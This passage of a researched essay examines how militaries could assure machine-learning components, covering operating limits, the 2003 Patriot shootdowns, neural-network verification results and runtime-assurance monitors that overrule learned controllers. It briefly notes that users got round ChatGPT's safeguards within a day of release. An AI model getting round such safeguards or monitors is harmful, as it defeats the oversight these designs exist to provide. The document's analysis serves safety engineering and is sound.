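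Aviation engineers start from the mission. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (2023) defines the operational domain as all the foreseeable conditions in which a product should fulfil its missions. One example is the flight envelope, the combinations of altitude and speed at which an aircraft type must work properly. An army needs to list both the conditions its missions involve and the conditions its classifier can handle. Where the classifier can't handle the mission's conditions, the army needs another way to find tanks.

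*Certified ML Object Detection for Surveillance Missions* (2024) applies the idea to a system that looks for intruding drones. Experts supplied scenarios that specify the environmental conditions, the moving objects (drones, birds and others), the fixed scenery, and attributes of each, such as the sun's position.

Mattioli and colleagues say the usual reason for shortening the list of conditions is to make testing far more manageable. The vehicle classifier's list produced 76,800 combinations, and testing each to a failure rate of one in a thousand would take about 230 million trials in total. Limiting the list to two kinds of weather, two of light, one season and two kinds of terrain leaves 1,280 combinations, which would take about 3.8 million trials.

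Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, reach a similar view about AI agents, which choose their own steps towards a goal. They reviewed 240 documented testing practices and found that they could not support broad claims about a whole system, though narrower claims, such as one about a bounded set of missions, might be supportable once the methods mature. They also suggest giving the remaining uncertainty an expiry condition and an owner. For example, the classifier's approval might lapse after 60 days or when the enemy fields a new vehicle.

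### Known and unknown, safe and hazardous

Someone still has to find out which conditions belong on the list. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), usually called ISO 21448, gives car makers a method. The older standard, ISO 26262, covers faults in electronics and software and assumes that the intended function is safe. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing is broken, for instance because a system misperceives its surroundings. ISO notes that such causes are particularly relevant to machine learning. An example is a classifier that wrongly flags a bus while every circuit is working.

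The method sorts scenarios into four groups by whether engineers know about them and whether they lead to dangerous behaviour. The groups might look like this for the vehicle classifier.

| | Safe | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | A tank on a dry road at noon, which the classifier flags | A bus in the shade of trees, which it flagged in trials |
| Unknown | A new model of tractor, which it would correctly ignore | A lorry carrying a long steel pipe, which it would flag as a tank |

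The aim is to shrink both hazardous groups. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) sets out the steps. Engineers identify hazards, including those outside the design domain, and decide how much residual risk is acceptable. They look for weaknesses and for triggering conditions, the circumstances that turn a weakness into dangerous behaviour. If the risk is too high, they change the system or restrict its use and start again. Otherwise they test the known scenarios, search for unknown ones with long trials on real roads, and keep monitoring after release.

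Retraining a learned component can move scenarios that were safe back into the hazardous groups. Restricting its use avoids this risk. Keeping the classifier away from tree-lined roads, for example, doesn't change its weights, so the earlier test results still apply.

The standard's example of an acceptable risk concerns automatic emergency braking, which may brake for no reason and cause a crash from behind. The rate of unjustified braking must not exceed the rate at which human drivers cause rear-end collisions. To set the limit, engineers divide the distance all vehicles drive in a year by the number of such collisions. If a country's vehicles covered 600 billion kilometres and had 200,000 of these collisions, the limit would be one unjustified braking in three million kilometres. Showing with 95% confidence that a system meets this limit would take about nine million kilometres of driving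 without an unjustified braking. Betschinske and colleagues examined ways to reduce this test driving and found none that could fully replace it.

An army could use the benchmark by measuring how often trained analysts misidentify civilian vehicles in the same footage. The unknown scenarios are harder to address, because an army may not see the relevant roads, traffic and enemy until the war has started, whereas a car maker can drive for years on the roads its customers will use.

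### Military limits

Military planners can also limit the type of target, the area, the duration, the number of engagements and the presence of civilians. States discussed many of the same limits in Geneva. The limits on area, duration and number of engagements can work even when the neural network is wrong, because the first depends on navigation, the second on a clock, and the third on a counter or the number of missiles the aircraft carries.

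A limit on the type of target usually bounds what the system does, but it depends on the classifier identifying targets correctly. If the order is "tanks only" and the classifier mistakes a bus for a tank, the order does not protect the bus.

Limiting the type of target can prevent errors caused by outdated information. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then returns to civilian use before the strike. A tank carries much less of this risk because it is a military objective by nature. The ICRC therefore wants to restrict autonomous weapons to objectives of that kind and to ban those that target people.

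The table gives possible operating conditions for the vehicle classifier on its unarmed aircraft. The figures are illustrative.

| Condition | Limit | Who or what can check it in flight? |
|---|---|---|
| Area | One named 30-kilometre stretch of road | The aircraft, by satellite navigation if nobody is jamming it |
| Duration | Three hours per flight; approval lapses after 60 days | The aircraft's clock |
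| View | 500 to 1,500 metres up, camera 30 to 60 degrees below horizontal | The altimeter and camera mount |
| Light | Sun at least 15 degrees above the horizon | The aircraft, from time and position |
| Number | At most 20 flags an hour; beyond that, the operator searches unaided | A counter |
| Weather | No fog, snow or heavy rain over the road | The operator, from the picture |
| Civilians | No evacuation, refugee column or market-day traffic | The operator, with reports from the ground |
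| Use of flags | The operator identifies each vehicle independently before reporting it | The operator and the commander |
| Vehicle types | Only types in the test pictures | Nobody, for vehicles that both classifier and operator miss |
| Disguise | No netting or decoys unlike those in the tests | Nobody, if the disguise is good |
| Traffic | At least one vehicle in fifty is armoured | Nobody, until later intelligence arrives |

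The conditions in the last three rows are troubling because the error rate depends so heavily on them. If one vehicle in fifty is armoured, about two flags in three would be right, but if one in a thousand is, fewer than one in ten would be. The staff can estimate the share of armoured vehicles beforehand, but during the flight they can only assume that it stays within the limit. It would be sensible to record these conditions as assumptions and make a named intelligence officer responsible for reviewing them.

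### Two aircraft over Iraq

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot air defence units shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three people. Patriot's software classified objects using rules written by people rather than machine learning, but the shootdowns show how a classifier can fail when its rules, and the way its crews use it, don't suit the conditions.

The first loss came in the early hours of 23 March, local time, when a Patriot missile hit a Royal Air Force Tornado descending towards its base in Kuwait. The missile struck at about 18,000 feet and killed both crew members. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the Patriot crew were watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol on their screen indicated that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, was coming straight at them. Their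 equipment sent the coded "friend or foe" query and got no reply. They fired in self-defence, as their rules of engagement allowed.

The British board of inquiry found several contributory factors. Patriot's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were very broad because they were based on the many types available worldwide, and a Tornado beginning its descent met them. The board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known Iraqi threat. The Patriot crew had trained to react quickly and trust the system, with little practice in spotting false alarms. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

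The battery also lacked information. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so it reached headquarters through a radio relay at a neighbouring battery. It had not loaded the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted identification mode that all coalition aircraft used in Iraq. Its equipment for Mode 4, an encrypted mode, worked, but the Tornado's transponder had a fault, most likely a power failure that gave no warning in the cockpit.

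US Central Command, which ran the war, attributed the misidentification to the transponder and found no negligence by the battery's crew, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (American Forces Press Service, 2004). According to the British inquiry, the crew had about a minute to decide, but *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) puts the time at less than ten seconds. Hawley, a psychologist, led the US Army's internal work on the crews' vigilance after the losses.

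On 2 April, Patriot missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 returning to its carrier from central Iraq, killing the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. According to Central Command's summary, reported in the Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), one battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and told the command centre, which made the same mistake, as did a second battery seconds later. The three mistaken reports made each other seem more credible, and the centre ordered the launch of two missiles.

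Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, gives a different account. After the Tornado loss, commanders had kept the launchers on standby so they could take a second look before the system fired. Radar interference then produced a false track of a ballistic missile. The officer in charge ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare them. But the batteries were in automatic mode, in which Patriot fires unless somebody stops it, so the first available launcher fired. The missile's seeker searched for a ballistic missile that did not exist and found the F/A-18. By this account, the standby limit failed because commanders had added it without making sure that everyone knew what would happen when it was lifted.

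### Why the limits did not hold

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, called Patriot's operating philosophy, displays and software "a poor match to the conditions" of the war in Iraq. Patriot was largely automatic and its operators were trained to trust it, which would suit a heavy missile attack. In Iraq, however, it engaged nine ballistic missiles while the coalition flew some 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile. It succeeded against eight of the missiles and probably the ninth, so an evaluator who counted only enemy missiles would have passed it.

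The two losses amount to about one per 20,000 sorties, but they were two of the 11 engagements by US Patriot units, or 18%. A system that looks very reliable per sortie can therefore have a high error rate per engagement. The same effect makes most of the vehicle classifier's flags wrong on a civilian road.

Patriot already had a limit on the type of target it was allowed to engage. The Board notes that Patriot had no air defence role in the war. Its job was to stop ballistic missiles, and it could defend itself against anti-radiation missiles. That limit didn't protect either aircraft, because in both cases the system reported a target of a permitted type.

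The Army had earlier evidence of the problem. Hawley reports that operational tests had shown Patriot misclassifying objects, but that crews' training and procedures did not address this. Developers assumed that operators would compensate and never tested the assumption. The conditions of use had also changed. When Patriot entered service in the 1980s, the Army's guidance to crews was not to use automatic mode. After Patriot's apparent success against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991, the Army came to rely on that mode.

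Engineers could read the rules in this case, so anyone who examined the criteria for an anti-radiation missile could have asked whether a descending Tornado met them. A neural network's weights contain no written criteria to examine, so with a learned component the army would have to find an overly broad category through testing.

### Leaving the conditions unnoticed

The Tornado left its conditions of use without anyone noticing. The crew could follow the procedures for a failed transponder only if they knew it had failed. Afterwards the head of RAF Strike Command recommended that every aircraft check its transponder with a control authority after take-off, and that engineers make the cockpit warning cover every kind of failure. Both measures help people detect a failure that would otherwise be hidden. The army might test the vehicle classifier in a similar way by driving a few of its own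 armoured vehicles down the road each morning to see whether the classifier flags them. This would reveal a dirty lens or a bad software update, though not a new kind of enemy netting. A monitoring program might catch some other departures from the conditions of use.

An enemy can also force the system outside the operating conditions set for it. ISO 21448 offers limited help because it leaves attacks on a vehicle's security weaknesses to another standard. Its worked example also assumes that dangerous events happen independently and at a constant rate. That may be reasonable for unjustified braking, but not for errors an enemy deliberately provokes.

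Written limits can help the enemy. If enemy commanders learn that the classifier is used only when the sun is at least 15 degrees above the horizon, they can move their tanks at dusk. If they jam satellite navigation, the aircraft can no longer confirm that it is over the approved road, and under a strict reading of the rules it would have to return. A self-driving car that leaves its approved conditions can usually pull over, but an army still has to find the enemy's tanks when it can't use the classifier. The fallback therefore needs planning and practice too, even if it is only an operator searching the footage without the classifier.

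### The price of tight limits

Several moderate limits can combine into a severe one. Suppose the light is good enough for 50% of the time, the weather for 70%, the aircraft can keep to the right height for 80%, and the road is free of unusual civilian traffic for 60%. If these conditions are independent, all four hold only about 17% of the time.

After the F/A-18 loss, the US Air Force took away Patriot units' authority to fire, even in self-defence. The units then needed specific permission for each engagement, which they often could not get in the short time that a ballistic missile allows. Hawley judged that the decision "took Patriot out of the fight". By luck, Iraq fired no more missiles for Patriot to stop, so the limit did no harm.

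Engineers can recover some of the lost value by setting separate limits for separate situations. *When and How Severely* (2026) tested how much sensor noise an AI driving planner could tolerate, and found that a single limit for all six driving scenarios was too cautious for four of them. It proposes a noise limit for each scenario and a limit on how often errors are severe. The classifier could have a looser weather limit over open desert than in a town. But someone then has to know which limit applies, and the F/A-18 case shows that a confused crew can badly misuse a sensible precaution.

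### Capping the harm

Supporters of limits can reply that some limits work even if nobody can predict the component. Suppose the army arms the aircraft and allows it to attack every vehicle that the classifier flags. If λ civilian vehicles pass per hour, the flight lasts t hours, the classifier wrongly flags a fraction f of them, and the aircraft can make at most k attacks, then

expected attacks on civilian vehicles ≤ the smaller of k and λ × t × f

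If 40 civilian vehicles an hour use a road and the false alarm rate is 1%, the expected number of civilian vehicles attacked during a three-hour flight is at most 1.2. On a road with five civilian vehicles an hour, it is at most 0.15. If an unfamiliar kind of snow raised the false alarm rate to 30%, the classifier would wrongly flag 36 vehicles on the busier road, but an aircraft with two missiles could attack only two. The limits on area and time reduce how many civilian vehicles the system encounters, whatever its error rate, and the missile count caps the number of attacks even if every flag is wrong.

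This is a strong argument for limits on number, area and time, which testing cannot replace. It is strongest when the limit is physical, such as an empty missile rail. If the limit is in software, something more trustworthy than the classifier has to enforce it.

Capping the number of attacks does not cap the number of deaths. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes fired two missiles at an airliner that its crew took for an Iranian fighter, killing all 290 people on board. A cap also does not limit the harm from failing to attack, since an aircraft that does not fire may let a tank column reach friendly troops. Nor does it limit the political consequences of a single attack on a neutral country's forces.

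With a cap per aircraft, the number of possible wrong attacks also grows with the fleet. Five hundred aircraft with two missiles each could make a thousand wrong attacks, and because the aircraft share the same weights, many of those attacks could happen on the same morning. A fleet-wide limit would help, for example by grounding every aircraft after the first confirmed error, but only if someone confirms that error quickly.

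The unarmed aircraft carries no missiles, so the number of missiles cannot limit the harm its errors cause. A false report can stay in a target database long after the three-hour flight, and other units can act on it without knowing the conditions in which the classifier was meant to work. To limit that harm, the army would have to attach those conditions and an expiry time to every report.

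## What can be proved about a neural network?

Limits on use reduce the range of situations a component will meet, but testers can still try only a sample of them. Formal verification can cover them all. It is a mathematical proof that for every input in a stated set, the output stays in a stated set. If f is the network, X the set of inputs and Y the set of acceptable outputs, the claim to prove is

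f(x) is in Y for every x in X

A program called a verifier searches for an exception, meaning an input in X whose output lies outside Y. If it finds one, the claim is false and engineers have a concrete failure to study. If it shows that no exception can exist, the claim is proved. It may also run out of time without an answer. A proof covers every input in X, not just a sample, so even an enemy searching for an exception there can't find one. But it doesn't cover inputs outside X, and it can't show that X and Y were the right sets to choose.

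### A network small enough to check by hand

Take a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1, and the output

y = max(0, x₁ − x₂) + max(0, x₂ − x₁)

The function max(0, z), called a ReLU, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. It is a very common choice for the nonlinear step in a neural network. Suppose engineers want to prove that y never exceeds 1.5.

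The fastest method is interval arithmetic, which tracks only the lowest and highest values each quantity could have. The difference x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1, so the first term lies between 0 and 1. The second term has the same range, and adding the two gives a range of 0 to 2 for y. That range is correct but too loose to prove the claim. y could reach 2 only if x₁ were both larger and smaller than x₂, but interval arithmetic does not rule this out because it treats the two terms as independent.

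Splitting the problem into cases fixes this. If x₁ is at least x₂, the second term is 0 and the first is x₁ − x₂, which is at most 1. If x₁ is below x₂, the first term is 0 and the second is at most 1. So y lies between 0 and 1, its true range, and the claim holds.

Each ReLU either passes its input through or returns 0, so checking a network with n of them can require up to 2ⁿ cases. For 300 ReLUs, that is about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that the general problem is NP-complete, so no known method stays fast in the worst case as networks grow.

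The leading tools use a compromise. When z is between −1 and 1, max(0, z) never rises above the straight line (z + 1)/2, so

y ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 + (x₂ − x₁ + 1)/2 = 1

The inputs cancel, and the bound is exact without any splitting. In larger networks the bound is rarely exact, because the gaps between the lines and the ReLUs add up from layer to layer. The tool therefore uses a method called branch and bound. It calculates a bound, splits the problem in two if the bound is too loose, and repeats this on each part until it has settled them all.

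### Forty-five networks that keep aircraft apart

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft. It uses the position, heading and speed of a nearby aircraft to decide whether its own aircraft is clear of conflict or should turn left or right, weakly or strongly. Its developers first stored the right advice in a lookup table of more than two gigabytes, which worried them because certified aircraft computers have little memory. They trained 45 small networks to imitate the table, and these take up less than three megabytes in total. Each network has five inputs, five outputs and 300 ReLUs.

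Earlier certification work had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz and colleagues considered this insufficient for the networks because they could still give bad advice between the tested points. They wrote ten properties, such as that a network never reports "clear of conflict" in certain encounters with an intruder directly ahead, and checked each on between one and 45 networks. Their verifier, Reluplex, produced 130 proofs and 36 counterexamples, and timed out on five problems. It often split only about a tenth of the ReLUs before the bounds determined the rest. Even so, the 41 proofs of one property took about 110 hours in total.

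One counterexample was an input on which a network disagreed with the lookup table, a fault that retraining was meant to correct. The other 35 all violated one property, that "clear of conflict" should never be the worst-rated advice when the intruder is distant and slow. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice, so they may continue a turn when the intruder is already far away. On reflection, the researchers found this behaviour acceptable, so the verifier had helped to expose a mistake in the property.

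### The 2026 competition

Verifiers have improved greatly since then. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) compares 13 tools on the same problems, using rented computers of equal cost. A correct answer earned 10 points and an incorrect one lost 150. The ACAS Xu set had 186 problems, each with a time limit of 116 seconds. Three tools solved all of them, each producing 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples. A deliberately minimal tool that uses straight-line bounds but never splits completed only 54 of the 139 proofs.

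The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94%. The table shows its results on some of the sets.

| Network | Inputs | Weights | Property | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 13,000 | Advice suits the encounter | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Drone controller | 6 | 275 | Flight stays stable | 68 | 12 | 0 |
| Controller that taxis an aircraft by camera | 4 | 203,000 | Output stays close to a simple formula | 59 | 1 | 0 |
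| Classifiers for 100 kinds of object | 3,072 | 2.5–3.8 million | Same label after small pixel changes | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Small vision transformers, a newer type of classifier | 3,072 | 68,000–76,000 | Same label after small pixel changes | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| VGGNet-16, a large image classifier | Up to 150,528 | 138 million | Same label after pixel changes | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 2,700–12,000 | 0.9–1.8 million | Same label after small pixel changes | 0 | 36 | 9 |

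These success rates do not apply to pictures chosen at random, because the 100-object and transformer sets exclude pictures that a fast method could settle, and some of the VGGNet-16 problems change only one pixel. Still, the winner had no trouble with the largest network but did have trouble with the small transformers, so the number of weights is a poor guide to difficulty.

Verifiers also make mistakes. One of the winner's answers counted as incorrect, on a set built around hard-to-find counterexamples. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, but the scoring can't confirm them, because a false proof loses points only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. Ten of ACT's answers on other sets counted as incorrect. Rounding is another problem, because many verification methods assume exact arithmetic, while real chips round their results. For a safety-critical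 component, engineers would want a proof that a separate, simpler program can check. Ladner and colleagues hope to require such proofs eventually.

### Why proofs suit controllers better than classifiers

The ACAS Xu networks are unusually good candidates for proof. They have only five inputs, each a physical measurement, so engineers can express "an intruder directly ahead, 500 to 1,000 metres away and closing" as a range for each input. The developers also had the lookup table, so they knew the right advice before they trained the networks. A flight controller with a few dozen inputs is harder to verify, but its engineers can still write useful properties, for example that it never commands a dive below a certain height.

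For the vehicle classifier, the set X that matters is "all pictures that show an armoured vehicle", and nobody can write that set down in pixels. Verifiers therefore usually start from one picture that a person has already labelled, and try to prove that small changes to its pixels don't change the label. If x is the picture, the property is

label(x′) = label(x) whenever every |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε

With ε = 2/255, each brightness value can move up or down by at most two of its 255 steps. Even a tiny picture of 32 by 32 pixels then has up to 5³⁰⁷² variants, a number with more than 2,000 digits and far too many to test. The proof is useful against faint electronic noise, or against an enemy who can slightly alter the video feed.

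But the property concerns only stability, so it can be proved even where a classifier mistakes a bus for a tank. The changes are also very small. A passing cloud, netting or a different viewing angle can shift most of a picture's pixels by far more than two steps. One competition set does cover real camera movements, in indoor scenes, but only movements of around a hundredth of a millimetre.

A stricter measure, certified accuracy, counts only the test pictures that a network labels correctly and for which a verifier has proved that no small change alters the label. Ladner and colleagues give figures for networks trained specifically to be verifiable, on a standard set of photographs in ten categories. One network labelled 83.5% of the pictures correctly and had a certified accuracy of 66.0% for changes of up to two steps. Another with the same design, trained to withstand changes of up to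 eight steps, labelled 57.2% correctly and had a certified accuracy of 35.5%. An army that wanted protection against larger changes might have to accept many more mistakes on unaltered pictures.

Without special training, a network's stability can be poor. One of the three traffic-sign classifiers in the table was 96% accurate on German road signs, but no tool proved any stability property for any of them. Results were better for a simplified object detector, whose task is closer to the vehicle classifier's. In 66 of 72 problems, the winning tool proved that at least one of the detector's boxes would still find the same object after any permitted change.

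### A generator in front of the camera

Engineers can verify a component against more realistic image changes by placing an image generator in front of it. The taxiing controller in the table works from camera pictures. The verifier treats the generator and the controller as one network with four inputs: the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading error, and two numbers that vary the look of the surroundings. The generator turns these into a picture, which the controller uses to steer. The proofs become manageable again because the combined network has only four inputs.

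An army could try the same with tanks by training a generator to draw a tank from any angle and in any light, then proving that the classifier flags every picture the generator can produce. This proof would be far more useful than one of stability under tiny pixel changes. But the generator is also a learned component, and its pictures serve as a substitute for the missing specification. If it never learned to draw wartime netting, the proof doesn't cover netting and wouldn't reveal the omission.

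Language raises a similar problem. One competition set contains small networks that classify sentences, including questions to medical chatbots. A language model first turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and the verifier checks only the small network that classifies the list. α,β-CROWN settled all 1,080 problems, but none of these proofs covers the language model, which is harder to understand than the small network.

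### From outputs to outcomes

A proof about ACAS Xu's advice doesn't show that two aircraft will miss each other, because that also depends on how the aircraft respond. Katz and colleagues left that question for later work. To prove anything about outcomes, engineers need a mathematical model of the world around the component.

The drone problems in the table include such a model, which is itself a small neural network trained to approximate how a four-rotor drone moves in two dimensions. The 68 proofs therefore apply to the approximation, and to a real drone only as far as it moves the way the network predicts. A gust of wind or a chipped rotor may be enough to make it move differently.

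Proving that a dogfighting agent like the one in the AlphaDogfight Trials avoids collisions would also require a model of its opponent. Engineers could allow the opponent any manoeuvre that its aircraft can physically perform, without guessing its intentions. But perhaps no agent can be guaranteed to avoid a faster opponent trying to ram it. Engineers would then have to assume something about the enemy's behaviour, and the enemy could break that assumption.

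### Which guarantees are achievable?

In *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023) conclude that guaranteeing zero failures is infeasible in practice because the environment is too uncertain, the networks are too large to analyse, and there is no specification to verify against. They add that neural network failures are so easy to find that a perfect network for a real task probably doesn't exist.

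Their point about size is partly out of date. In 2023 they put the limit for one important family of methods at about 10,000 hidden neurons, but the 2026 competition included proofs about a network with 138 million weights. Their conclusion also seems too sweeping for small controllers, since the ACAS Xu proofs completely rule out certain bad advice. But faster verifiers don't supply the missing specification for a battlefield classifier or make its environment less uncertain.

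Bensalem and colleagues propose a statistical guarantee instead:

P(error rate ≤ ε) > 1 − δ

With ε = 0.001 and δ = 0.05, 3,000 trials without a failure can support this kind of claim. The claim would cover the network together with a runtime monitor, which would compare each input with recorded cases in which the network had been right or wrong and issue a warning when the input looks risky. The guarantee would then combine the error rate among inputs the monitor accepts with the probability that it can judge a new input. The proposal leaves the derivation of that combined figure for future work. It also acknowledges that a monitor that rejects every input would make the system perfectly safe but useless.

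This is probably the strongest guarantee an army can currently get for an image classifier. But it relies on sampling, so, like a test result, it no longer holds once the enemy changes the mix of inputs.

### Guaranteed safe AI and its critics

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), whose 17 authors include the prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, is much more ambitious. It calls for high-risk AI systems to come with a quantitative guarantee built from three parts: a world model, which describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings; a safety specification, which describes the acceptable effects; and a verifier, which shows that the system meets the specification according to the model. The guarantee may be a full proof or an upper limit on the probability of harm.

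They argue that tests can't give strong assurance against adversaries, who may be better than the testers at finding dangerous inputs. They point out that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users got round its safeguards within a day of its release. They also compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better engineering theory later brought the rate below 0.4% per decade. The comparison is encouraging, but bridge engineers can write down the load a bridge must carry, whereas the intended function of a neural network is often hard to specify.

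Critics focus on the world model. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) argues that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules, and that even with such rules, software would struggle to get accurate enough data about the world. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds says the framework has "just moved [the problem] around a bit", because someone still has to show that the model matches reality. He would rather spend the time working out directly what could go wrong.

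Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated this objection. They reply that every method of making AI safe rests on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes those assumptions explicit. The model can also include its own uncertainty. If it is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a property proved for n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ.

That formula shows how accurate a model has to be. Suppose a flight controller acts ten times a second, so an hour's flight has 36,000 steps. If the model may be wrong once in 10,000 steps, the formula guarantees safety for the hour with a probability of less than 3%. The real probability could be much higher, since many model errors are harmless, but the proof doesn't show that. To guarantee 99%, the model could be wrong at most once in about 3.6 million steps. Engineers may achieve that for a model of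 an aircraft's own motion in calm air, but it is hard to imagine a model predicting traffic on a road in a war zone that accurately.

The proponents are right that explicit assumptions are useful. Reviewers can challenge an assumption such as "no vehicle on this road exceeds 120 kilometres an hour", and a monitor can check whether it holds. But engineers can write assumptions down without a proof, and writing them down doesn't make them true.

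### Does AI that writes proofs remove the obstacle?

Writing proofs used to take experts a very long time, which is one reason few engineers verified even ordinary software this way. Galois, a company that sells formal verification, concludes in *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This* that AI can now automate the hardest and slowest parts of the work. It points out that AI systems have helped solve long-standing mathematical problems posed by Paul Erdős and have translated modern proofs into a form that a computer can check.

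The results of the 2026 competition support this. A team at Stony Brook University had the AI coding agent Claude Code write the second-place tool, Vibecheck, over two months. It scored 2,279 points to the winner's 2,344, and none of its answers counted as incorrect. An older verifier from the same university, nnenum, came eleventh.

So the shortage of skilled labour is no longer a strong argument against formal verification. The gain is largest where the property is easy to state, such as "This program never writes outside its own memory", which is precise and means the same for almost every program. Military software has many such properties, including in the code that surrounds a neural network.

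The vehicle classifier's difficulty is in specification, before proof begins. Delseny and colleagues list specifiability and verifiability as separate challenges, and better proof-writing addresses only the second. Even a very good prover needs a statement to prove, and "flags armoured vehicles" is not yet one. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that specifications become harder to write as the setting becomes more open-ended. One approach they suggest is to write the specification in logic and use neural networks to define difficult words. That brings back the grounding problem, because the rule "never fire at an ambulance" would depend on what a second network classifies as an ambulance.

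Readers of *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a post that defends the framework, disagreed along similar lines. One expected automated theorem proving to become powerful and widely available soon, which has largely happened. Another asked how anyone could model human psychology cautiously enough to cover everything people might do, a problem that better theorem provers don't solve.

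AI may still help with specifications indirectly, by drafting candidate properties. A verifier can then search for inputs that violate them. Some of those inputs will reveal a fault in the network, and others, like the 35 ACAS Xu counterexamples, will reveal that the property was wrong. Engineers could go through many rounds in a week, but in each one somebody with authority has to decide what the component should have done, for example whether it should have flagged a peacekeeping force's white armoured car.

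## Can a simpler system overrule the learned one in time?

Although engineers can't write down everything a learned component should do, they can often list a few things the whole system must never do, such as flying below a certain height or driving into a minefield. In a design called runtime assurance, a simpler device takes control before the neural network breaks one of these limits, so engineers can enforce them without proving anything about the network.

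### Four parts and a deadline

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes how a simpler system can overrule a learned one. An untrusted component, such as a neural network, proposes a command. A trusted monitor checks whether the system would still be recoverable after carrying it out. If so, a switch lets the command through; otherwise, the switch replaces it with one from a trusted backup, such as full braking. "Trusted" means that engineers have verified the part by ordinary methods, which is feasible because the monitor, switch and backup can be small programs with clear specifications.

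The switch must happen while the backup can still keep the system safe. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour, which hasn't crashed yet but can't brake in time. The monitor therefore has to act at the last point from which the car can stop.

Suppose a vehicle is heading for a minefield at 20 metres per second, or 72 kilometres an hour. Its brakes are guaranteed to slow it by 5 m/s², and they take effect 0.2 seconds after the monitor's decision. If v is the speed, t the delay and a the braking, the vehicle needs

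v × t + v² / (2a) = 20 × 0.2 + 20² / (2 × 5) = 4 + 40 = 44 metres

The monitor must overrule the network at least 44 metres before the boundary. At half the speed, 12 metres would be enough.

This calculation doesn't depend on how the network works. Hobbs and colleagues point out that verifying the safety mechanism gets no harder as the main controller grows more complex, and that engineers don't have to repeat the verification when the controller changes. This is a great advantage for learned components, because engineers have to gather much of the test evidence about a network again after each retraining.

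The calculation depends on the brakes, the road and the sensors. If mud halves the braking to 2.5 m/s², the vehicle needs 84 metres to stop, and one overruled at 44 metres would enter the minefield at about 14 metres per second. The "guaranteed" braking therefore has to be the weakest that can occur under the approved operating conditions. If the position reading can be wrong by 5 metres, the margin has to include those 5 metres. If the monitor checks only five times a second, the vehicle can travel another 4 metres between checks.

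### Sudden and gradual intervention

In the Simplex architecture, the oldest of these designs, the network has full control until the monitor switches to the backup. Some versions return control to the network as soon as the system is safe again, while others leave the backup in control until a separate condition is met.

A formula determines when the vehicle switches. For an aircraft among mountains, it may be easier for the monitor to simulate the backup manoeuvre repeatedly during flight and switch when the simulated path comes too close to the ground. The simulated manoeuvre has to end in a state the system can safely maintain. A ground vehicle can stop, but an aeroplane has to keep flying, perhaps in a circle.

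Barrier functions allow a more gradual intervention. Engineers define a number h that measures the remaining safety margin. Ignoring the 0.2-second delay, the vehicle's margin is its distance to the boundary minus its braking distance:

h = d − v² / (2a)

The safety filter then permits only commands that satisfy

rate of change of h ≥ −α × h

The rule limits how fast the margin may shrink, and this limit falls as the margin gets smaller. At zero, the margin may not shrink at all, so a vehicle that starts with a positive margin never crosses the boundary. The constant α sets how quickly the vehicle may use up its margin. With α at 0.5 per second and a speed of 20 metres per second, the rule gives the following results.

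| Distance to boundary | Margin h | What the filter permits |
|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 60 m | Acceleration of up to 2.5 m/s² |
| 80 m | 40 m | Constant speed, but no acceleration |
| 60 m | 20 m | Only braking of 2.5 m/s² or more |
| 40 m | 0 m | Only full braking, 5 m/s² |

Within these limits, the filter chooses the command closest to the network's own. It intervenes earlier than a simple switch would, but more gently.

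### What the network must still show

ASTM International's F3269 is an aviation standard for this design. *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues, 2023) cites the 2021 version and examines what happens when the untrusted function is a learned one. Civil aviation grades the rigour of development from level A, the strictest, to level E. If the monitor, switch and backup must meet level A, runtime assurance allows a lower level for the network, but current practice still requires at least level C.

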